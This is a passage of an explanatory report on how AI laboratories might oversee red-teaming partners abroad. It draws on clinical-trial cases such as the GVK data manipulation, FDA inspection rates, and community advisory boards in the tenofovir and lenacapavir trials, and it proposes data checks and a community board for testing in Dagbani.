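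In January 2015 the agency's experts recommended suspending the medicines that depended on GVK's data. Companies asked them to re-examine seven, and the experts cleared one. The final list, in May, covered about 700 forms and strengths of medicines. About 300 others stayed on the market because their makers had enough evidence from other sources. The European Commission made the decision binding in July. National authorities could keep a medicine on sale if patients had no good alternative, and its maker then had 12 months to supply new data. The agency found no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work.

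Companies lost sales because the contractor's staff had manipulated data, but those with a second source of evidence avoided the loss. This is the most useful detail for an AI laboratory, which could easily end up relying on one contractor for everything it knows about a language.

After the suspensions, European regulators found irregularities at two more Indian contractors, Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad and Synapse Labs in Pune. The European Medicines Agency's *Synapse* describes faulty study data and inadequate computer systems at Synapse Labs, which led to a binding decision in May 2024. Synapse Labs had tested over 400 medicines for companies in the European Union, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. The three Indian cases do not show that Indian contractors are less honest than others, because India does a great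 deal of this work and inspectors go there often.

### How rarely inspectors visit

A sponsor cannot count on a regulator to catch such faults. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covered every drug and biological product that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008 on the basis of trial data. Foreign trials contributed data to 80% of the applications. The FDA had inspected 0.7% of the foreign sites and 1.9% of the American ones. It mostly chose sites with many participants, so its inspections covered a larger share of participants than of sites.

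That percentage has no current equivalent, because the FDA keeps no full list of the sites and people who carry out trials. *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, could count only inspections. Between October 2011 and March 2023, 28% of the FDA's inspections of drug research were abroad. India had 730, compared with 192 in Canada and 46 in China. An application for a new brand-name drug can name dozens or hundreds of investigators, and the FDA usually visits three to five of them.

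FDA inspections fell by nearly half after 2017, which agency officials blamed mostly on the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. Inspections have since recovered, rising from about 650 in fiscal 2021 to over 1,000 in both 2024 and 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* include 609 inspections of clinical investigators and 137 inspections of studies that compare generic drugs with the originals, but the figures combine American and foreign sites.

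In September 2026, senior FDA officials promised closer oversight of foreign sites. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reports that the agency has already added inspectors at its China office and elsewhere. The law firm Goodwin, which advises drug companies, warns in *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) that the FDA may disregard data from a site it cannot inspect. Sponsors therefore have a commercial reason to choose hosts that will open their records. No regulator similarly inspects an AI laboratory's annotators in Ghana, so the laboratory must do the checking itself or pay someone independent to do it.

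### What a sponsor still owes when others do the work

The ICH good-clinical-practice guideline holds the sponsor ultimately responsible, however much of the work a contractor does. The sponsor therefore has to judge whether a contractor is suitable before hiring it, and should have access to its procedures and performance figures. The agreement must let the sponsor's monitors, its auditors and regulators see the original records.

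When a trial has several sponsors, they must document each sponsor's responsibilities, and any duty they don't assign falls on all of them. That rule would suit AI red-teaming exercises that involve an agency, a nonprofit and several developers. ICH also accepts a contractor's existing quality system if it is fit for purpose, so a university doesn't have to rebuild its procedures for each new sponsor.

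Monitors check the work as it proceeds, and they must not take part in running the trial at the site they monitor. Auditors, who must be independent of the trial, examine whether the whole system works, including the monitoring. Regulators should not routinely ask for the audit reports, so that auditors can write frankly. Where relevant, the sponsor also sets acceptable ranges in advance, for example for missing data, and must look for a systematic cause if a result falls outside them.

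### When the funder leaves

Even honest hosts can fail their participants if their funding stops. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in US foreign development aid, and within days the US Agency for International Development told the organisations it funded to stop work, including on trials in progress. Stephanie Nolen of The New York Times found more than 30 interrupted studies with volunteers already in the researchers' care. In one South African trial, women were wearing an experimental vaginal ring designed to prevent HIV and pregnancy. The researchers defied the order by calling them in to remove the rings.

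A consortium led by the South African Medical Research Council was about to give the first doses of an experimental HIV vaccine when its American funding stopped. South African research groups laid off staff, and an institution that loses trained trial nurses cannot quickly replace them when funding returns. Press reports of individual trials don't give a reliable total of the people affected, but they show that ending a trial costs money, because someone still has to examine the participants and answer their questions after the sponsor stops paying.

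The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, disrupted hosts in a different way. American universities had long passed part of their NIH grants to partners abroad as subawards. On 1 May 2025, NIH announced that it would not issue new or renewed grants with foreign subawards until it had a system for tracking the money separately. Until then, a partner whose grant came up for renewal could not be sure of having money for the next year's salaries. Under the new system, the foreign institution receives its own award, linked to the main grant. This could eventually make hosts less dependent on American universities, but each host then needs administrators who can manage a US government grant.

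### Which tasks a laboratory can hand over

A partner can do most of the work of red teaming. A local institution can recruit and train the testers, write the prompts, judge the answers and explain the harm, and the exercises in Singapore and Africa are direct evidence that partners can do much of this. The laboratory has to keep the decision to fix, delay or release a model, because no one else can carry it out. It also has to keep responsibility for the result. If a model causes harm in Dagbani, the laboratory should not be able to defend itself by saying that its contractor found nothing, just as GVK's customers could not. This rule is based on an analogy with clinical trials, and no regulator imposes it on AI laboratories.

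Someone other than the partner should also check its data. If the partner subcontracts annotation, the laboratory needs to know who is reading the answers. A contractor might bill for native speakers but use an AI model to judge the answers, and the finished spreadsheet might not show this.

### Checking a partner's data

AI laboratories have an advantage over drug companies when testing runs on their own platforms, because their servers record each prompt and answer, which makes it hard for a partner to invent a conversation. Human judgements are easier to fake or make carelessly, so checks should concentrate on them.

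**Duplicate annotation** means having a second person, outside the partner institution, judge a sample of the same answers without seeing the first verdict. The raw agreement rate can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If two annotators each called 60% of answers harmful at random, they would still agree on 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If two annotators with these same rates agree on 85% of answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

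Low agreement does not prove bad work. The annotators in Singapore disagreed in good faith over borderline cases, and two honest people in Tamale might well disagree about the letter to the chief. The laboratory should therefore follow the trial guideline by agreeing on an acceptable range in advance and investigating any result outside it. Docking the partner's pay for disagreement would teach its annotators to guess the second reader's answer.

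**Seeded cases** are answers with a known correct verdict, mixed in with the rest to catch people who are not reading. Someone who picks "harmful" or "harmless" at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten seeded cases right. The cases have to be clear, and someone who knows the place should write them. The partner should know that seeded cases exist but not which they are.

**Audits** check the working records behind the verdicts to establish, for example, who judged each answer, when, and whether that person exists and speaks the language. A random sample can be fairly small if the problem is widespread. If 5% of the records are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are false, the sample must be about 300 to have the same chance. These figures assume the auditor recognises a false record on sight, which is optimistic, given that GVK's manipulation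 went on for years before the French inspection.

For the most serious harms, a laboratory should also have a second institution repeat part of the test from scratch. The 300 medicines that survived the GVK suspensions support this recommendation. Repeating tests is the most expensive check, so a laboratory that demanded it for every harm in every language would probably test fewer languages. A yearly audit and a modest duplicate sample are enough for routine work.

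### Paying for bad news

The funding should make it safe for a partner to report that the model is dangerous or that the partner's own work has gone wrong, for instance because an annotator copied a colleague's verdicts.

Payment should depend on completing the work, not on what it finds. A bonus for each weakness encourages exaggeration. Testers in Singapore earned points for biased answers, and annotators rejected a large share of what they flagged. There was no comparison group working without points, so we can't tell how much the incentive contributed, and the evidence from AI testing is suggestive at best. Paying for a clean result would be worse, because it would reward partners for not looking. When a partner reports its own mistake, the laboratory should pay for the repeat work, at least the first time, because otherwise partners will report few mistakes.

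KEMRI-Wellcome's arrangement suggests separating core funding from project funding. The laboratory would fund a few permanent posts for several years and pay separately for each round of tests. A team that reported a serious weakness would then keep its salaries even if the next round were delayed. Someone outside the group that builds the model should decide on renewal. No study has compared partners with and without core funding, in trials or in AI testing, so this recommendation is an inference from one example.

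The 2025 terminations justify asking funders to also promise notice and money to close down properly. An abrupt end is less dangerous here than in the ring trial, because testers have no devices in their bodies. But the partner still has staff on contracts, sensitive material to store or destroy, and weaknesses it reported that nobody has retested. Six months' notice would be a reasonable minimum for a partner with permanent staff. The closing money should be held in the partner's own account or by a third party from the start, since a funder that withdraws suddenly may also break its promises.

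### A partner that depends on one laboratory

The rules are hardest to follow when the partner has little other income. Suppose the university in northern Ghana has set up a language-testing centre that costs $300,000 a year, and the American laboratory pays $240,000 of it. If the laboratory leaves, the centre loses $20,000 a month. Covering six months' notice would therefore take a reserve of $120,000, and severance pay and safe data storage might take another $30,000. The laboratory would have to set aside $150,000 at the outset, more than half of what it pays the centre in a year.

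With that reserve, the centre can survive for six months after a sudden break while it looks for other work. It can also dispute a result with the laboratory, provided that a third party decides the cases on which the two sides' annotators disagree. Otherwise the laboratory would judge the work of a centre that could not risk objecting.

Even with the reserve, the director is under pressure to please the laboratory. The director knows that most of the staff would leave in the seventh month after funding stopped, so the laboratory may never need to threaten anything. Core funding from the same laboratory doesn't solve this either, just as KEMRI-Wellcome's core funding from Wellcome gives it little protection against Wellcome.

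A cap on the share of a centre's income that may come from one laboratory would exclude partners in places with no other funders. A better rule would let the share start high and fall over, say, five years, while the laboratory helps the centre win other customers and lets it use the same tools and trained staff for them. Several laboratories could also pay into a common fund, as European governments do for trials, so that no single company decides whether the centre survives. Competing companies may not agree to this, and nobody has tried it for red teaming on any scale.

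Until the centre has other income, the laboratory can rely on it for prompts, local knowledge and reports of weaknesses, because a partner has little reason to invent faults in its main customer's chatbot. The centre's favourable findings deserve more caution. If it finds the chatbot safe in Dagbani, an institution the laboratory does not fund should repeat the most important tests before anyone treats the finding as independent.

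## Community advisory boards

An outside institution can repeat the tests in Dagbani, but its staff may know no better than the first team what an accusation of witchcraft does to a widow. Clinical trials try to bring in this knowledge through community advisory boards, which are standing groups of local people who advise researchers on a study but usually have no power to stop it. According to *Good participatory practice* (2011), a guideline from the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS (UNAIDS), members meet the research team regularly, tell local people about planned and current trials, and report local customs and worries to the researchers. Members may be former participants, people living with HIV, religious leaders or people who live near the clinic.

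Several other bodies are easy to mistake for one.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community advisory board | Local people | Advises on the study as a whole | Usually the whole trial, sometimes many trials |
| Ethics committee | Scientists and lay members independent of the trial | Approves or refuses the study | Permanent |
| Data and safety monitoring board | Outside experts | Reviews the accumulating results and recommends whether to go on | One trial |
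| Focus group | People whom researchers invite to discuss a topic | Gives its views | Usually one session |
| Panel of technical experts | Specialists | Answers technical questions | As long as the organiser wants |

The community board and the ethics committee may both review a consent form, but only the committee can reject it. A focus group disbands after its session, so unlike a board, it can't ask the researchers months later how they used its advice. The experts who ranked harms for Singapore's challenge were closer to a technical panel than a community board, since IMDA recruited them for their professional expertise and for a single exercise.

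### From AIDS protests to a condition of funding

Community advisory boards came out of American AIDS activism. *Stakeholder engagement to inform HIV clinical trials* (Day, Blumberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how the NIH set them up in the 1980s, after campaigns by the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), to help design and carry out its HIV trials. *Forming and implementing community advisory boards in low- and middle-income countries* (Zhao, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019) says the NIH made boards compulsory in 1987, but activists founded ACT UP only that year, so the requirement may have come slightly later.

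The first boards in low- and middle-income countries followed in the late 1990s, as the NIH's trial network grew. American funding explains much of the spread. The recommendations on community involvement from NIAID (2009), the NIH institute for infectious diseases, require a board at each of its HIV trial networks and sites. Zhao and colleagues found published descriptions of 88 boards in 26 low- and middle-income countries. Of these boards, 17 were in South Africa, and 60% advised on HIV research. The model has therefore been little tested outside HIV, whose patients are unusually well organised.

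After protests helped to stop two trials of the drug tenofovir in 2004 and 2005, UNAIDS brought researchers, funders and activists together to discuss what had gone wrong. With AVAC, an HIV prevention advocacy organisation, it published the Good Participatory Practice guidelines in 2007 and revised them in 2011. They cover how sponsors and research teams should deal with everyone a trial affects, on 16 topics from choosing a site to providing access to the product afterwards. Researchers and each affected group are supposed to agree on whether the group will be informed, consulted, treated as a collaborator or given decisions to make. A community advisory board is only one of the methods, and UNAIDS considers it "necessary but not sufficient" in many places. Other bodies have since written versions of the guidelines for tuberculosis trials, and WHO has written one for trials during dangerous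 outbreaks (Gobat et al.).

### How a board works

**Selection.** Some communities elect their board members, but more often the research team chooses them, alone or with local leaders. Zhao and colleagues mention one board for which chiefs or health workers chose every member. At South African vaccine sites, an improvised meeting elected one person to represent 50 families. *The role of community advisory boards in community-based HIV clinical trials* (Pancras, Sunguya and colleagues, 2022) examines a board in Tanzania. The research centre or local government leaders appointed its members, who served for three years and needed a new contract with the centre to stay on.

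The sponsor or the trial site usually pays for the board. Of 34 boards whose funding Zhao and colleagues could trace, 14 belonged to projects that the NIH funded entirely, and only one, in South Africa, had purely domestic funding. The Tanzanian members received compensation for their time and travel but no salary. Their neighbours assumed they were salaried, partly because Tanzanians associate the word "board" with well-paid government posts. One member said that a participant who gets 15,000 shillings (about $6.50) for transport concludes that a board member must earn millions. Pancras and colleagues suggest replacing the word "board" with "group". Members typically train for several days before the board starts work, mainly on medicine and the goals of the research. Only seven of the 83 publications in the 2019 review mentioned any training in ethics.

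NIAID wants community input before the protocol is final, starting when researchers form their question. On paper, members of a site's board comment on the concept, the design and the consent form, and members of the network's board join the team that writes the protocol. In practice, a board at one clinic probably has more influence over the consent form than over the design, because every site in a multinational trial has to follow the same protocol. Some boards also join late. Researchers in Malawi admitted that they had not invited the boards to meetings or given them the necessary background at the beginning of their trial.

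Researchers may reject a community advisory board's advice. Under the UNAIDS guideline, they have to keep written records of each request, concern and recommendation, what they did about it, and anything still unresolved. The board should also have a way to bypass the local team and take a dispute to the sponsor. The guideline doesn't require researchers to publish these records or give reasons for a refusal, so outsiders can seldom tell how much of a board's advice the researchers followed.

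### What the studies found

*Community Consultation in HIV Prevention Research* (Morin, Maiorana and colleagues, 2003), an early study, drew on interviews with 36 board members and 31 researchers at six sites, in Los Angeles, Birmingham (Alabama), Philadelphia, Harare, Lima and Chiang Mai. The interviewees said that boards had helped to develop protocols, recruit and keep participants, and notice and settle ethical problems. These accounts may be too favorable, however, because research staff at each site helped to find the interviewees, who were judging an arrangement they had built themselves.

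Five years later, *Building community partnerships* (Morin, Morfit and colleagues, 2008) looked more closely at the boards in Lima, Chiang Mai and Chitungwiza, a town near Harare, and also drew on focus groups with trial participants. Two of the three boards had found new ways to represent people when new studies began, and all three had started to campaign on local needs beyond HIV prevention. This is good evidence that a board can take on work beyond the purpose researchers set it up for, but it doesn't show how often that happens, and the study warns that case studies do not generalise.

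The 2019 review covers far more places but in less depth. Only 20 of its 83 publications focused on a board, while the others mentioned one when describing a larger project. Fourteen gave details of what a board had achieved, such as simpler consent forms and better recruitment. Problems came up more often. Twenty-three publications mentioned members' or residents' limited knowledge of science, and 18 mentioned unequal or unstable power. On the border between Thailand and Myanmar, 12 of a board's 14 founding members did not speak English well, and the researchers could not understand the local languages. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of this literature gives the research teams' side.

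In the Tanzanian study, Pancras and colleagues interviewed ten researchers and ethics committee members and held three focus groups with 18 board members. The board members simplified consent forms and countered rumours that researchers were infecting people with HIV. They also told researchers where to find volunteers and traced participants who had stopped coming. UNAIDS says that board members are not research staff and do not carry out trial procedures such as recruitment, so the Tanzanian board had moved some way towards working for the trial. Pancras and colleagues conclude that most of the board's roles seemed to aid the research team. The members were modest about their role in protecting participants, and one said that it was hard to recognise the risks of research "because we are not scientists".

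Other reviews suggest that researchers seek advice early in a study and rarely later. Of the 108 studies that Day and colleagues collected, 49 sought advice on the protocol and 47 on recruitment, but only 11 on how to share the findings and three on the results. AMJ's *How Youth Advisory Boards Inform HIV Research* summarises a 2026 review by Chima and colleagues, which found ten published studies of such boards from five countries. Several described changes to a study after young people gave advice, but none had formally evaluated the advisory arrangement.

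Nobody has shown that boards change outcomes. Researchers would need to compare similar trials with and without boards, and count injuries, dropouts, participants who misunderstood the consent form, or trials that collapsed. None of the studies above includes such a comparison. Simply comparing sites with and without boards would mislead, because a well-run site with good local relations is also more likely to have an active board. Studies also miss boards that failed or were forgotten. In Tanzania, only one board was still active, and Pancras and colleagues could not reach members of the others, which had dissolved when their trials ended. They did not interview the community that the active board represented either.

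MacQueen and Auerbach (2018), in *It is not just about "the trial"*, agree that systematic evaluation is rare and call for more than anecdotal evidence. The interviews support a narrower claim. Board members and researchers in very different countries describe the same kinds of change, mostly to consent forms, recruitment and the way researchers explain the trial, so these changes probably did happen.

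### Tenofovir in Cambodia and Cameroon

The Cambodian trial was to test whether a daily tenofovir pill could protect women from HIV. An American and an Australian university planned it with Cambodia's national AIDS centre for 960 sex workers in Phnom Penh. Half would get a placebo. According to *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model*, every woman would also get $5 a visit, free condoms, counselling, and tests and treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

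The Women's Network for Unity, a union of Cambodian sex workers, asked for insurance to cover medical care for injuries from a trial of tenofovir for HIV prevention. The researchers refused. In July 2004 activists protested at the international AIDS conference in Bangkok and shut down the stand of Gilead, the drug's maker. *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* (Singh and Mills, 2005) reports that they complained of poor counselling, no guaranteed care for women who became infected or fell ill from the drug, and too little say in the trial's design. Cambodia's prime minister then halted the trial. *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon* and MacQueen and Auerbach's account both place the halt before recruitment, but some later accounts say that women had already joined.

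In Cameroon, the trial of the same pill had enrolled 400 people when a French television documentary and the activist group Act Up–Paris accused the organiser, Family Health International, of employing only five counsellors for them and of deliberately letting participants become infected with HIV. The health minister suspended the trial in February 2005. An inquiry commissioned by the ministry rejected rumours that participants had been injected with HIV and that the pills contained it. It recommended letting the trial resume once the sponsors had corrected certain administrative problems. When Singh and Mills wrote that summer, staff were still following up the participants but were not giving out tenofovir or placebo.

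Before the closures, the advice had changed almost nothing. For *HIV prevention clinical trials' community engagement guidelines*, Folayan and Peterson (2020) carried out 62 interviews about the tenofovir trials between 2005 and 2011. They found that local groups had written letters, asked for meetings and raised specific points about the protocol, and that the researchers had either not replied or said no. In Cameroon, advocates had wanted female condoms for the sex workers in the trial and guaranteed HIV treatment for anyone who became infected. Later international guidance adopted both ideas. In Thailand, where a similar trial among people who inject drugs continued, the organisers amended the protocol to include access to harm-reduction programmes.

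Folayan belonged to a Nigerian advocacy society that took part in the dispute, and the researchers remember it differently. The researchers told Singh and Mills that they had developed the trials with the host countries, designed the consent process after research among West African participants, and involved activist groups, but had failed to reach the wider activist community. The African protocols did promise antiretroviral treatment to people who became infected, once they met WHO's criteria. PATH's *Research Rashomon* (2009), a set of case studies based on extensive interviews, presents no single version as the real story.

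Singh and Mills recommended putting activists on community advisory boards, as one of several ways to prevent such disputes. This might have helped, but the sex workers' union had already reached the researchers, who refused its request. If the researchers could ignore the board's advice, they could have refused again. The closures also had a downside for the people the activists wanted to protect, because they delayed an answer on whether the pill worked. Pills that combine tenofovir with a second drug later became an established way to prevent HIV.

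### Lenacapavir and the PURPOSE trials

Gilead handled community advice very differently when it tested lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV. PURPOSE 1 enrolled women in South Africa and Uganda. PURPOSE 2 enrolled men who have sex with men, transgender people and non-binary people, at first in Brazil, Peru, South Africa and the United States. The drug was highly effective in both trials.

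For each trial, Gilead set up a Global Community Accountability Group of about 20 advocates, in addition to the boards at individual sites. In Gilead's *Global Community Accountability Groups Pave Way Forward for Inclusive Clinical Trials*, the company's head of HIV prevention research says the groups started nearly a year before enrolment, before the company developed the protocols. For PURPOSE 2, advocates applied online, and Gilead chose them for their personal experience and their expertise in HIV research and in advising on trials. It paid them for their time.

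The record of what changed is much better here than for most boards. Cespedes, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive strategies to optimize engagement of Black, Hispanic/Latinx, transgender, and nonbinary individuals*, list each piece of advice on PURPOSE 2 beside the resulting change:

- The trial admitted transgender men, non-binary people, and 16- and 17-year-olds.
- Participants who became pregnant could stay on the drug if they consented again.
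- Researchers would check whether lenacapavir interacts with hormone therapy, a common worry among transgender people.
- Anyone who became infected would start treatment quickly, and the trial would follow them until the treatment controlled the virus.

Gilead employees are among the authors. The list combines the group's advice with advice from others the company consulted. It leaves out advice Gilead rejected, so it can't show how often the company followed the group's advice.

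Credit is harder to assign in PURPOSE 1. Researchers normally test a drug in adults before adolescents, but this was the first large late-stage HIV prevention trial to deliberately include 16- and 17-year-olds from the start, according to Healio's *How researchers were able to enroll adolescents in landmark HIV trial* (2025). A site's advisory board led a "community consent process" for them, and parents also gave consent. AVAC's *Embedding Good Participatory Practice in PURPOSE 1* (2026) credits the accountability group with helping to bring about both the inclusion of adolescents and the rule that women who became pregnant could stay in the trial. Gilead says only that the group "advised on and confirmed" the importance of including pregnant women, and Cespedes and colleagues mention in passing that the company already planned to include them in PURPOSE 1. These accounts are compatible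 if the group gave its advice while Gilead was still forming the plan, but they don't establish that Gilead would otherwise have excluded these women.

AVAC's own staff sat on the group, so its praise is partly for its own work. It also criticises Gilead for disbanding the PURPOSE 1 group after the results, when most decisions about licences, prices and supply were still to come. Saidy Brown, an HIV activist and member of the group, thought it would have made sense for the partnership to continue.

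The PURPOSE trials avoided the fate of the tenofovir trials, but too much else had changed to conclude that early engagement was the reason. By 2021 preventive drugs had been shown to work, HIV treatment was far easier to get in Africa, and advocates had spent 15 years learning how trials work. A more defensible lesson is that in both periods local advocates asked for specific, practical changes, many of which sponsors later accepted. Getting those changes accepted took protests and the collapse of two trials in 2004, whereas in PURPOSE it took a meeting before the protocol was final.

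### Capture, representation and power

The most obvious objection to boards is that researchers can capture them. If a research centre appoints the members, pays their allowances and decides whether to renew their terms, a member who objects too often may lose the seat. UNAIDS replies that boards are "intended to be an independent advisory voice" whoever pays for them, but stating that aim does not make them independent. Few poor districts could fund a board themselves, however. Publishing the allowances and giving members fixed terms that researchers cannot cut short would address more of the objection.

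Members may also differ from the participants they represent. Chiefs choose people they know, and sponsors want people who can read a protocol, as Gilead did, but such people are rarely typical patients. More typical members may hesitate to raise objections, since some of those in the 2019 review thought it improper to question a doctor. AVAC describes a partial solution. Years before PURPOSE 1, it and its partners built a coalition of African advocates who learned about HIV research, and many of them later joined the accountability group. This preparation takes too long for a sponsor who needs a board next month.

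Folayan and Peterson argue that the Good Participatory Practice guidelines themselves let researchers count meetings as proof of engagement while keeping full control of the design. MacQueen and Auerbach report that advocates also fear engagement is turning into "window dressing", and in 2025 Gobat and colleagues still listed tokenism among the field's problems. As alternatives, Folayan and Peterson suggest that communities negotiate the terms of a trial as a contract, or that participants become workers with wages, unions and the protection of labour law.

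Defenders of purely advisory boards can answer that a veto would let a dozen unelected people deny a whole district a trial that many of its residents want, and that an ethics committee can already refuse a dangerous study. Advice without a veto can also achieve a lot, as PURPOSE 2 suggests. These are good arguments against giving a board power over the whole study, but they are much weaker against smaller powers, such as control over one part of the work or the right to a reasoned reply. Such powers would have placed very little burden on the tenofovir researchers.

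### Do AI laboratories have such boards?

None of the AI exercises described so far had a community advisory board in this sense. Local people helped choose the harms in Singapore and in Google's Amplify pilot, but they did so as experts or project staff. No standing group of residents could ask afterwards what the organisers had done with the results. The advisory groups that technology companies have announced are mostly panels of specialists. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which dates from October 2025, consists mainly of researchers and clinicians. Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, has more power than any trial board because it can overrule the company on individual posts. But its members are prominent specialists, and it mainly judges decisions about social media content. A laboratory may have a local board that it has never publicised.

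*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of token participation in AI development, or "participation-washing", and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A red-team tester in Tamale who writes 200 prompts to the laboratory's specification is participating as a worker. If the laboratory then announces that it has consulted the people of northern Ghana, it is misrepresenting that work as community influence. Even real consultation may not be enough, as Adan and colleagues' African cases showed.

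### A board for red teaming

The proposal below applies lessons from clinical trials to the hypothetical Dagbani project. It is based on analogy, except for the evidence from Singapore's challenge that local people identify harms a general list can miss.

The board would have about twelve members, who might include a teacher, a radio presenter, a market trader, a religious leader, some young people who use chatbots daily, a former tester, and someone from an organisation that helps women accused of witchcraft. An accused woman should be able to advise through the organisation, because she might be in danger if her name appeared on a public list. Local associations would nominate members, and a body outside both the laboratory and the university would choose among them and hold the money for a full three-year term. Employees of the laboratory, the university project or the government could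 attend when invited but not vote.

| Matter | What the board sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm | The draft list and the annotators' guide, before testing starts | Decide what a fifth of the prompts will test; advise on the rest |
| Tester welfare | Complaints and the number of people who quit, without names | Pause a task for up to five working days |
| Release of findings | A draft summary in Dagbani and English | Comment, and add a statement of its own |

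The first power is the most important. In a round of 1,000 prompts, 200 would test harms the board chose, even if the laboratory thought them minor. The share is negotiable, but the board needs some part of the test that the laboratory cannot overrule. Otherwise the laboratory could agree that witchcraft accusations are worth testing and still not test them for years. The laboratory would keep control of most prompts and could still compare languages.

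The power to pause a task goes beyond the powers trial boards normally have. The pause is short because the board may be wrong and testers could lose income. The board could not veto publication, since prominent local people might want to suppress an embarrassing result. But its members could point out that a summary makes a whole ethnic group look superstitious, or that a published prompt would show people how to write the threatening letter.

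To advise on tests of a confidential model, the board needs the harm list, the guide, a sample of prompts and answers in Dagbani, and the overall results, but not the model's weights, code or release date. A laboratory could use code names for unreleased models, as IMDA did for the models in its challenge, and keep prompts about weapons out of the board's remit. Members would sign an agreement not to reveal an unreleased model's answers until a fixed date.

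However, board members cannot represent their neighbours if secrecy rules stop them from talking to them. The agreement should therefore let members publicly discuss the harm definitions, the board's own advice and the treatment of testers from the start. Members could then ask at the mosque or the market whether a polite letter to the chief about a cat would frighten people, without mentioning any model.

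The laboratory would reply in writing to each recommendation within 30 days, saying whether it accepts, partly accepts or refuses it, and why. A named person would sign the reply. If the board were still dissatisfied, the question would go to a senior manager outside the team that builds the model. Suppose the board asks the laboratory to treat any request for a letter about night-time visits and sick children as dangerous. The laboratory might refuse, because the rule would also block a mother who is writing to a clinic, and offer to flag only letters that name a neighbour. The board could accept that offer or argue against it, knowing the laboratory's reasons. Both sides would publish the list of recommendations and replies once a year, with confidential details removed. UNAIDS already asks for such records in trials. The published list would also include refusals, which the PURPOSE 2 list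 lacks.

Community advisory boards make sense where a laboratory tests repeatedly. If each meeting costs $2,000 in allowances, travel and interpreting, four meetings a year cost $8,000, which is less than 3% of the testing centre's $300,000 budget in the earlier example. Part of a coordinator's salary would be an additional cost. For a single weekend of testing in nine countries, nine boards would be excessive, and a few focus groups with a promise of written feedback would be enough.

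A laboratory could also measure whether the board improves its tests, which would be easier than in medicine because nobody's health depends on the comparison. It might randomly assign 20 testers to its own harm list and 20 to the board's revised version, and give both groups the same hours. Annotators who don't know which list a tester used would count the distinct weaknesses each group found. Their scoring guide could bias the count, because annotators using the laboratory's definitions may reject the letter about the cat, while the board's definitions favour the board's list by design. The fairest approach is to score every answer under both guides and publish both totals. With 20 testers in each group, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance, so the laboratory would have to repeat the comparison in other languages before relying on it.

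## Ethics dumping and double standards

Medical researchers use the term "ethics dumping" for moving research to a place with weaker protection when the rules at home would forbid or severely restrict it. A laboratory might take a task to Ghana because people at home would have refused to allow it. A community board in Ghana can object to a task brought there, but it has little say over why the laboratory chose Ghana.

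### The definition and its neighbours

According to *Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2021), the European Commission coined the term in 2014 to describe ethically sensitive research that European organisations carry out elsewhere using methods that Europeans would reject as unethical at home. Schroeder and colleagues extend the term to all high-income countries and apply it to projects that meet three criteria. The project is an international collaboration in a low- or middle-income country, with at least one partner from a high-income country. It includes something that would be unethical, prohibited or severely restricted in the country of that partner's home institution. It also harms or exploits participants, local researchers, communities or institutions, or damages animals or the environment.

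A reckless study that happens to hurt nobody therefore meets the Commission's definition but not the three criteria. A laboratory deciding whether to start a project needs the Commission's definition, because it can't yet know who will be harmed.

Schroeder and colleagues sorted 28 cases into six kinds of behaviour, but only one, double standards, closely matches the definition of ethics dumping. Some of the cases stretch the definition. For example, an American university planned a genetically modified banana to treat vitamin A deficiency in Uganda, which already had ordinary bananas richer in the relevant nutrient. The project was patronising and wasteful, but it fits the definition poorly because the human feeding trials took place among students in the United States. The collection also can't show how common ethics dumping is, because the team set out to find examples of it.

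Other problems look similar but need different remedies. The manipulation of heart recordings at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, for instance, would also have been fraud in Paris. Weak inspection may have made the fraud easier to hide, but the remedy is to detect it, which doesn't require comparing standards.

Legitimate local adaptation changes the form of a protection but keeps its purpose. In Kenya, one community refused to join a study because its staff wore badges with the medical emblem of a snake around a rod, and the snake was a local symbol of the Devil. Researchers can remove the badge, or read a consent form aloud to people who can't read, without lowering any standard.

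Exploitation by consent is the hardest to separate. People agree to a bargain and may even gain from it, but the terms are unfair. In 1995 an American university team collected blood from tens of thousands of poor villagers in the Chinese province of Anhui. The villagers got a meal and at most $3 for expenses and lost work, while a drug company that helped pay for the project attracted millions in investment. Schroeder and colleagues count this as ethics dumping. But American volunteers often give research samples for little or nothing too, so the complaint about payment, at least, is about how the parties divided the gains. Benefit sharing might have fixed that, but a higher standard of consent would not have.

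### The AZT trials

The longest-running argument over double standards concerns the standard of care, the treatment that participants should receive if they do not get the new product. The argument peaked over trials in pregnant women with HIV.

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT could stop many women with HIV from infecting their babies. The women took it during pregnancy and labour, and the babies took it for six weeks. HIV infected 8.3% of babies in the AZT group and 25.5% in the placebo group. American doctors soon adopted the treatment. But the drug alone cost about $800 for each mother and child, the women needed a drip during labour, and they did not breastfeed. Few African or Asian health services could meet these requirements, so researchers devised shorter courses of tablets and compared them with a placebo.

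Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, criticized these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. In 15 of the 16 trials they counted in developing countries, some or all of the women got no antiretroviral drugs. The US government funded nine of those 15. In the two trials under way in the United States, every woman had access to the drugs.

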